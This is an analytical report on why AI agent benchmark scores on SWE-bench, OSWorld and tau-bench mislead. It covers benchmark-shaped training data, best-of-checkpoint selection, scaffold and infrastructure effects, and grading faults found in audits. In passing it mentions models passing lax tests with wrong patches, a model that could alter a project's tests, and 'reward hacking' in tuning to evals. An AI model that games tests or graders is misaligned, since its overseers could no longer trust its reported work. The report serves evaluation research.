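Small details of the training tasks can change a model's habits. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on tasks that used the code of a hidden test as the issue text. These tasks made it unnecessary to reproduce the bug, and the model learned to skip that step. It tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary issue text.

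SWE-smith is also a clear case of selection. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on each kind of bug and compared the results on SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on undone pull requests scored 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for rewritten functions, 8.6% for the simple program's bugs and 5.7% for inserted mistakes. They had expected undone pull requests to do best because these most resemble SWE-bench. They then produced more data of the top two kinds for the final model and reported its score on SWE-bench Verified too. The small models' scores were too close for this choice to explain a gain of 33 points, but it did fit the training data to the test.

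Other groups changed the grader or the source of the tasks. *R2E-Gym* (2025) relied less on issues and tests written by people. Yang and colleagues list its model at 34.4% on Verified. A better-known figure of 51% comes from a system that attempts each task 26 times. SWE-RL, by Wei and colleagues, rewarded the model for text that resembled the human fix, without running the code during training. It reached 41.0% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

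*daVinci-Env* (2026) introduces OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 environments from more than 12,800 repositories, and reports scores on Verified of 62.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 66.0% for a 72-billion-parameter one. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, like those in the two earlier projects. In about 15 months, researchers raised the score for models of the same size and generation from 20.6% to 62.4%, mainly by changing what happened after pretraining. SWE-bench scores can therefore rise without any improvement in the underlying language models.

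It is less clear whether real or invented bugs make better training material. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model trained on SWE-smith's tasks did slightly worse than one trained the same way on SWE-Gym's, even though SWE-smith is about 20 times larger. The paper concludes that real tasks are worth more than large numbers of synthetic ones. This conclusion favors the paper's own dataset, Scale-SWE, which is a large set of real tasks. Newer training sets are moving away from SWE-bench's format. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a shift towards more programming languages and towards tasks that require writing a whole repository from a specification.

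### ScaleCUA and computer use

GitHub has bugs with tests already attached, but there is no similar archive for desktop work, so researchers have to create a grader along with each task. Lv and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, used language models to do this. One model proposed a task and a script to check the result. Another reviewed whether the instruction was clear and the script made sense. A third tried the task in a running virtual machine to check that the goal was reachable and the script graded the result correctly. An accepted task cost about a dollar. The process produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed all the filters for use in reinforcement learning.

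Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, scored 41.8% on OSWorld before this training and 68.7% after it, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.9%.

Experts checked the grading scripts' results on 100 attempts at the OSWorld-style tasks and agreed with 78 of them. The scripts had passed nine attempts that the experts considered failures and failed 13 that they considered successes. The model still improved, which suggests that training can work despite a fair amount of error in the reward.

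Lv and colleagues also checked 1,049 of the training tasks for overlap with OSWorld. None had the same instruction, two had almost the same goal, and 22 reused one of OSWorld's checking scripts. This is good evidence against copying, but the training tasks cover the same ten groups of applications as the benchmark, on the same operating system, so the model was trained on very similar tasks.

| Training set | Tasks | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | Source |
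| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 20.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Scale-SWE | Not stated | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 64.0% | *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | Qwen2.5, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | 62.4% | *daVinci-Env* |
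| ScaleCUA | Nearly 3,000 | Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld | 41.8% | 68.7% | Lv and colleagues |

Other computer-use projects work similarly. *EvoCUA* (2026), on the Meituan model of that name, describes a system that writes each instruction together with the program that checks whether it was carried out, then removes tasks that overlap with test tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) imitates OSWorld more openly. Its prompts tell a language model that it is part of an "OSWorld task synthesis system". Separate prompts ask for the starting state, the grader, and plausible mistakes such as a skipped step, presumably to make sure the grader rejects them.

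### How companies describe their training

Companies describe using the same methods on a larger scale. The Kimi Team (2025) at Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments, and reports scores of 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 66.1% on τ²-bench. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes infrastructure for running tens of thousands of isolated test environments at once. The team trained specialist models for five areas, including bug fixing, web development and command-line work, and combined their skills in a single model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first training phase that adds to the model's knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

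Cognition says it trained SWE-2.1 by "pure reinforcement learning" on Moonshot's Kimi K3. It had trained the previous version, SWE-2, the same way on the same model, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the new tasks and methods added. SWE-2.1 scored 17 points higher than SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0, 26 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 22 points higher on SWE Marathon. Cognition had widened the training tasks to include science, performance engineering and cybersecurity, with lengths from a few minutes to many hours. It had also changed the training method to stop the length of the model's attempts from fluctuating, which used to make training unstable. Cognition reports that scores on tasks kept out of training rose steadily over many days.

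The largest of these gains is on Terminal-Bench, an outside test, so work on Cognition's own FrontierCode may have helped but cannot explain all of them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, working with the company's researchers to define what makes a code change acceptable. The same criteria could guide the design of training tasks.

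Training that helped an earlier Cognition model on a benchmark caused problems elsewhere. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the model learned to think harder and work for longer on difficult SWE-Bench Pro problems, but tended to overthink and check its work too often when Cognition's staff used it.

### The market for environments

Large developers buy many of their environments and build others. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell environments. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

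Most interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive use costs four or five times as much. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks, a thousand times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. The environment company Mechanize puts the cost of computing at about $2,400 per task during training, which helps explain the price of tasks, since a cheap one with a faulty grader can waste more money than it saves.

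The sellers of training environments include start-ups, older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, and software firms that build environments around their own products. Developers also have in-house teams, partly to keep their training priorities secret. An employee at one start-up estimated that there were 10 or 20 requests for training environments for every request for a benchmark.

Some of this material closely follows the public tests. Barber and Denain describe fixing bugs in the style of SWE-bench Verified as a typical coding task, and the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. But one founder said coding environments were moving beyond that style towards a whole workplace with an issue tracker and a code editor. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was a major area of growth. Buyers appear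 to want skills they can sell, only some of which benchmarks cover.

### Do developers build environments with the tests in mind?

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Ilya Sutskever that AI models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He replied that, from what he had heard, all the companies had teams producing new environments. He said that people deciding what to build "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the scores to look great at release, though he thought they did this inadvertently. Patel suggested that the human researchers were the real reward hackers.

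Sutskever knows the field well, but he was repeating what he had heard about other companies, and he had left OpenAI more than a year earlier. He also runs a company that is betting on new research rather than on more of the same training. The software company Snowflake likewise writes that models are "increasingly tuned" to public benchmarks, but it offers no evidence and was introducing its own benchmark at the time.

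The published projects are firmer evidence. Researchers copied SWE-bench's extraction script, compared training data by their effect on SWE-bench Verified scores, and named OSWorld in their prompts. They had little reason to hide this, since they wanted to show that a training method worked and the benchmark was the accepted test. A company launching a product has at least as much reason to want a high score. It would be surprising if none of them did the same, but outsiders can't tell from the scores how much they do it.

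### Does look-alike training teach general skill?

Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. On this view, a model can master the exercises and still lack the judgment of a person with the same score.

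Training on tasks that resemble SWE-bench raises a model's score by making it better at programming, because fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project requires skills that programmers need everywhere: reading code, forming a hypothesis and checking it. Pan and colleagues trained a model on 11 projects and saw gains on 12 others, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar code. Yang and colleagues found that 700 training examples produced better results on SWE-bench Verified when they came from more projects.

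They also trained a model on 700 examples from sympy, the algebra library, and tested it on 22 later sympy tasks. It solved 21.2% of them, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 700 examples from 100 projects. A stronger model improved from 33.3% to 42.4% after the same extra training, and in both cases performance on other projects fell slightly. The exact figures mean little with only 22 tasks, but the direction of the results suggests that part of what a model learns is familiarity with particular code.

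Evidence of transfer to quite different tasks is scarcer. *daVinci-Env* reports that the largest gains from training on software tasks were 12 points on mathematics benchmarks and five points on science benchmarks, without harm to the model's recall of facts. If "SWE-focused" is an accurate description, the training contained no mathematics exercises that could explain these gains. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transferred less well to other abilities.

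Some gains that look like transfer come from training on similar tasks. SWE-2.1 scored 80.0% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 36.1% for SWE-2. Cognition presents this as a benefit of broader training, but that training included cybersecurity tasks. ScaleCUA also had strong results on ScienceBoard, a test of scientific software, but Lv and colleagues had generated training tasks for that software. The evidence supports transfer between programming projects and a smaller amount beyond programming, but it doesn't support treating a high score on one benchmark as a measure of general ability.

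### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can raise a developer's reported result even when training hasn't improved the model. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 70%, meaning it would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks. The developer runs each checkpoint once on a 500-task benchmark and releases the one with the highest score.

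If the scores varied independently, each would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring checkpoint would therefore score nearly 74%, and chance alone would produce an apparent gain of almost four points.

The real figure is smaller because all 20 checkpoints are tested on the same 500 tasks. Some of the sampling error comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. If it contains unusually many easy bugs, all the scores go up, which gives no checkpoint an advantage over the others.

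For example, suppose every checkpoint always solves the same 300 tasks, never solves another 100, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 100. The average score is still 70%, but the checkpoints' scores can differ only on the last 100 tasks. The number solved has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or five tasks, which is one percentage point. The best of 20 checkpoints would score about 1.9 points above the average, half the earlier figure.

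Lv and colleagues' results suggest that this example is fairly realistic. When they ran each of their three models four times on OSWorld, the scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2 points, while the simple formula gives about 2.4 for a test of that size. At the measured level of variation, the best of 20 equal checkpoints would score roughly one to two points above their average. Real checkpoints would vary somewhat more, because two versions with the same overall ability can be good at different tasks.

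Testing more checkpoints makes only a modest difference. Lv and colleagues save a checkpoint every 25 rounds for up to 1,000 rounds, which gives up to 40 to choose from, and the best of 40 is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. A developer can remove the part of the bias that comes from luck on individual attempts by running the best-scoring checkpoint again and reporting only the new result. But that checkpoint may also happen to suit those particular 500 tasks, and only new tasks will correct for that. A lead of one or two points is much smaller than ScaleCUA's gain of 27 points on OSWorld, but it is larger than some of the margins by which models have set OSWorld records.

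## How much of a score comes from the scaffold and the settings?

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the SWE-bench team's published task-by-task results to compare leaderboard entries that run the same model in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points, which is larger than the 8.8-point range of the leaderboard's top 30 entries.

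Scaffold design doesn't explain all of these differences. Some teams worked harder on their entries than others, and some may have tuned model and scaffold together. Teams also kept changing their software; for example, three EPAM AI/Run entries, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. Even with an unchanged set-up, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A lead of two or three points could therefore be chance, but a gap of 15 points is well outside that range.

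### Tools and prompts

SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. These help a model that would otherwise read too much text at once or save broken code. A stripped-down version, mini-SWE-agent, leaves nearly everything to the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with SWE-agent. The survey cautions that such comparisons are not perfectly controlled.

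A model's score depends partly on whether it can use the scaffold's tools. When Brand and Denain ran models with SWE-agent's tools, some often failed to call them correctly and so failed the task, even if they might have understood the bug. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in their set-up, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed series of steps.

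The prompt can prevent failures that have little to do with programming skill. Epoch AI tells models not to modify a project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably rename a function and update the tests to match, but then fail the hidden tests, which still use the old name.

Anthropic measured a much larger effect on tau-bench. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning between actions, such as which rules apply after it looks up a booking. On the airline tasks, Anthropic reports that pass@1 rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when it combined the tool with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone helped less. On the shop tasks, where the policy is easier to follow, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. A similar tool added an average of 1.6 points on SWE-bench.

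The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the 20-point gain is about ten tasks. Anthropic also wrote the examples specifically for the airline tasks. The result is a fair guide to what a business could achieve by tuning an agent to its own rules, but a weaker guide to how the model would do under a policy nobody had prepared it for.

Examples in a prompt can also reveal answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests many models in shared scaffolds, used a scaffold whose prompt contained worked examples for tau-bench. According to HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline*, the team removed the results from that scaffold in December 2025 after discovering that the examples included tasks from the test.

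*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in all four of tau-bench's own scaffolds, on the same 15 shop tasks. GPT-4o's score ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across the scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. But an unchanged rerun of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold raised its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. With so few tasks, luck could account for a good part of the gaps between scaffolds. The more persuasive finding is that the ReAct scaffold came last for all three models.

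The interface between the scaffold and the model can also affect scores. Many scaffolds use a common interface that works with models from different companies but may not support all of a model's features. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common one, which is larger than most of the scaffold effects above.

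### Reasoning effort, memory and step limits

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, describes this as a way to trade speed and cost for quality. More reasoning usually helps on hard problems, but the best setting depends on the task. *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, reports that the ranking of effort settings depended on whether the model received feedback on its answers while it worked.

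The scaffold also controls how much of the attempt's history the model sees. Before each action, it normally sends the model the whole history, so a long attempt uses up tokens quickly and may eventually exceed the model's context window. A scaffold can avoid this by summarising or dropping old output, but may lose a detail the model needs later. It is hard to say how much this affects scores because, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out, public scaffolds differ in so many ways that their scores do not show which component made the difference.

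The effect of a step limit is easier to see. The OSWorld workbook that Yutori reproduces lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The median OSWorld task needs six actions, so 15 steps would usually be enough for an agent that made no mistakes. Real agents also use steps to look around, correct bad clicks and check their work. A higher limit doesn't always raise the score, though. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2% with 15 steps, 43.9% with 50 and 41.4% with 100.

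The workbook also records whether an agent can act by writing code and whether it chooses among several attempts at a task, so readers can see which scores are comparable.

| System | Step limit | Can act through code | Chooses among attempts | OSWorld-Verified score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 15 | No | No | 9.1% |
| o3 | 100 | No | No | 23.0% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 100 | No | No | 56.0% |
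| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 100 | Yes | No | 62.6% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 100 | Yes | Yes, ten | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | No | No | 72.1% |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 100 | Yes | Yes, ten | 72.6% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | Yes | No | 81.5% |

Putting OpenAI's o3 in Simular's Agent S2.5 framework more than doubled its score, with the same step limit and no ability to write code. Frameworks like this often use one model to plan the work and another to find where to click, which o3 may have struggled to do on its own.

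Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the best version of Agent S3 have nearly the same score, but Sonnet's was achieved without a framework and in one attempt. Comparing two rows shows which model is better at using a screen only if both rows have the same entries in the middle three columns and neither model was run in a framework.

The framework can still affect the score when those columns match. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3 with one attempt per task, 74.5% in a framework from Lenovo and 76.3% in one from the University of California, Santa Cruz. All three frameworks had 100 steps and could write code.

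### Many attempts, one submission

The more attempts a model makes at a task, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds. But the system has to submit a single answer without seeing the hidden tests, so it needs another way to pick a successful attempt. It might run the project's existing tests on each patch, have the model write new tests, take the most common answer, or ask another model to judge.

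CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write many patches for each issue, along with tests to check them. At least one patch was correct for 69.8% of the issues, but the system scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified after choosing one patch per issue. Better selection alone could have added up to 12.4 points. A full run cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue.

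The lab also applied its selection method to patches from other teams' top leaderboard entries and reached 66.2%, more than any of those entries had scored alone. The gains from combining systems are limited because leading systems tend to solve the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 449 of the 500 tasks. Even a perfect selector would therefore have reached 89.8% with their patches, compared with 79.2% for the best single entry.

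Anthropic used extra attempts in some of its headline results. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified in the ordinary set-up and 70.3% with a more elaborate method for combining attempts. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2% normally and 82.0% with parallel attempts. Both companies sell coding agents and were repeating Anthropic's numbers, but the gains of five to eight points are similar to the seven points that Agent S3 gained on OSWorld.

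Augment Code had tried a simpler version, with OpenAI's o1 choosing among Claude's patches. It decided not to pursue the idea because the extra attempts cost too much for everyday use. A customer might still pay for ten attempts at an important fix, but most users of coding agents get one attempt per task, so the single-attempt score better reflects what they can expect.

### The machine the agent runs on

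Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. Anthropic had treated the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit, so its servers stopped an attempt as soon as it used too much memory. The service behind the official leaderboard allowed brief overruns.

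Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold with six levels of resources. Between the strict limit and no limit, the share of tasks that failed because of environment errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by six points.

Fewer crashes explain only some of the rise. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods it could not use before.

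One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which under a strict limit uses up all the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher. Neither a tight limit, which rewards economical programming, nor a loose one, which rewards making full use of the machine, is obviously the right choice.

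SWE-bench is less sensitive to memory. Giving the agent five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, though Anthropic tested the effect thoroughly only on its own models. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when demand is high, but it hasn't measured this. It recommends being sceptical of leads under three points until the set-ups are known to match.

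When Cognition tested SWE-1.6 on SWE-bench Pro, different scaffolds handled time limits differently. Some graders also ran out of memory, so a correct patch could fail after the agent had finished.

### The case for a common scaffold

If two companies test their own models in their own scaffolds, a reader can't tell whether the higher score is due to the model or to the software built around it. Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what AI can do at its best.

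The SWE-bench team runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model uses the same small command-line scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed its new results because the AI companies had not produced them.

A common scaffold doesn't have to be the best one to give a useful comparison. HAL ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, using both SWE-agent and its own general-purpose scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Claude's lead was 22 points in both scaffolds.

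Recent strong models also seem to need less help from the scaffold than older models did. The testing company Vals AI ran recent models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 52.8%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%.

*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark on the software that runs AI models for large numbers of users, even found a slight advantage for the simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 75.5% with it, while Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark has 53 tasks, so the differences are about three tasks for Opus 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

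The scaffold may now affect cost more than accuracy. Snowflake ran Opus 5 on 65 of its own programming tasks in Claude Code, in the coding tool Cursor and in two modes of its own agent. The pass rates were similar, but one of Snowflake's modes was the cheapest, a result in which Snowflake had an interest. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for models with publicly available weights. However, most of the systems they tested solved more than 90% of the tasks in their revised version of SWE-bench Pro, which left little room for a better scaffold to improve accuracy.

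### When a common scaffold changes the ranking

Some models score very poorly in an unfamiliar scaffold. *SWE-Test* compared Terminus 2, a general scaffold that works through a command line, with two developers' own products. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 3.7% in Terminus 2 and 16.7% in Kimi Code. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.0% in Terminus 2 and 13.3% in Alibaba's product. Kimi made more tool calls in Terminus 2, so a lack of effort doesn't explain its lower score there.

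HAL got a similarly surprising result on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In HAL's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, behind the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini suggested using Claude Code instead. With it, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, while Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower than before.

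The HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* offers two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The team couldn't tell which was right. It had assumed that one scaffold would work reasonably well for all models, but after this result it considered looking for scaffolds suited to particular models.

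If Anthropic's tuning explains the difference, the low score partly reflects Opus 4.5's unfamiliarity with the scaffold. The high score then fairly represents what users get from the model in Claude Code, but perhaps not what they would get in other software.

CAIS tested models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus 2, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex to check its set-up.

| Model | Terminus 2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's own figure |
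| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | Not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures, but 6.2 points lower when both run in Terminus 2, the common scaffold. The gap shifts even more for the small GPT-5.4 nano, which is slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 in the developers' figures and 14 points behind in Terminus 2. A common scaffold can still favour one company's models, since all three OpenAI models did better in Codex than in Terminus 2, while the Claude models did about as well in Terminus 2 as in Anthropic's own tests, or better.

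Scores can also differ even with the same scaffold. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, the model scored three points below OpenAI's figure. Differences in hardware, time limits or luck could easily explain the gap.

When Cognition compared SWE-1.6 with Claude models on SWE-bench Pro, it ran the Claude models in three scaffolds and reported the best result. This helps protect a rival's model from being underrated because a scaffold suits it badly. Taking the highest figure for each model in the table above would put GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Opus 4.6 at 56.7%, a gap too small to show which is better. The method tends to overstate scores a little, as choosing the best of several checkpoints does, and it favours whichever model gets more tries.

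The most informative option is to publish both kinds of score. Since February 2026, Epoch AI has included results from Claude Code and Codex on SWE-bench Verified alongside those from its own scaffold. That month it also upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested key models. Their scores improved "significantly", although Epoch doesn't say by how much or which change was responsible. Its main graph now leaves out the older results. A chart that mixed old and new scores would make gains from Epoch's upgrades look like improvements in the models.

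## How many tasks are graded wrongly?

Even when two models run in the same scaffold, comparing them requires a grader that can tell correct work from faulty work. Rejecting correct work lowers a model's score, and accepting faulty work raises it. These errors partly cancel out in an average, so a believable score doesn't show that the grading is sound. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and tau-bench. In seven, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven also had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it.

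### Why a pull request's tests misjudge other people's code

Developers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to check their own fixes. The tests may call a new function by the name those developers chose, so they may fail someone else's patch for using a different name. The developers also had little reason to test for mistakes they hadn't made, so the tests may pass a patch that contains such a mistake.

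One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram-drawing program to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix included a new helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that handles type hints correctly in a function with another name therefore fails at the import, before the tests check anything.

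A task from the algebra library sympy has a different fault. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with nthroot_mod, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, in which the function misses the root zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

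### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both examples come from the audit OpenAI published in February 2026. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault an engineer reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint example. In 26 (18.8%), they checked for features missing from the description, as in the sympy example. The other seven (5.1%) had assorted problems. OpenAI considered all 82 extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

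The 59.4% describes only the audited tasks, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected those tasks for difficulty, and unfair tests make tasks harder, so the sample overrepresents tasks with unfair tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside the sample, but o3 solved them fairly reliably, so their tests must accept at least some correct solutions. The true share of tasks with unfairly strict tests is therefore probably not far above 16.4%. The audit provides much less evidence about lax tests. If a task's tests accept nearly any patch, o3 would have passed every time and the task would never have reached the reviewers.

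Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. Epoch based this on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged every fix and three annotators had vetted every task. But a merge shows only that the maintainers accepted that fix, and their tests may still reject a different correct one. It was also hard for the annotators to predict which other solutions a test might reject, whereas by 2026 anyone could collect hundreds of failed attempts and examine why they failed.

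### Wrong patches that pass

To find lax tests, researchers have to test patches that already passed more thoroughly. *UTBoost* (2025) did this with automatically generated test cases and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of 584 AI-written patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 failed the extra tests. Zhu and colleagues, citing this work, write that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were wrong as a result.

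A simpler check uses tests that the projects already have. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took the passing patches of three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of the developers' tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches were wrong, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points. One passing patch had rewritten a function for encoding data in an old format, but the result was apparently incompatible with the project's function for decoding that format.

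These are minimum figures, since a patch can pass every test the developers wrote and still contain a bug. They also apply to tools from early 2025, and better models may leave fewer bugs. But they show that some grading errors on SWE-bench Verified raise models' scores rather than lower them.

### SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, not only those a particular model had failed. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and several model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined each suspect task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspect task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's published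 estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

The engineers formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before reading the machine's analysis, so the similar totals are some evidence that the faults are real. But the two reviews did not always name the same fault, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. The pylint and sympy examples show two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. The third is a misleading prompt, as in an OpenLibrary task whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. All three cause correct work to be marked wrong. The fourth is low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Low coverage was the engineers'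 most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at only 4.1%, or 30 tasks.

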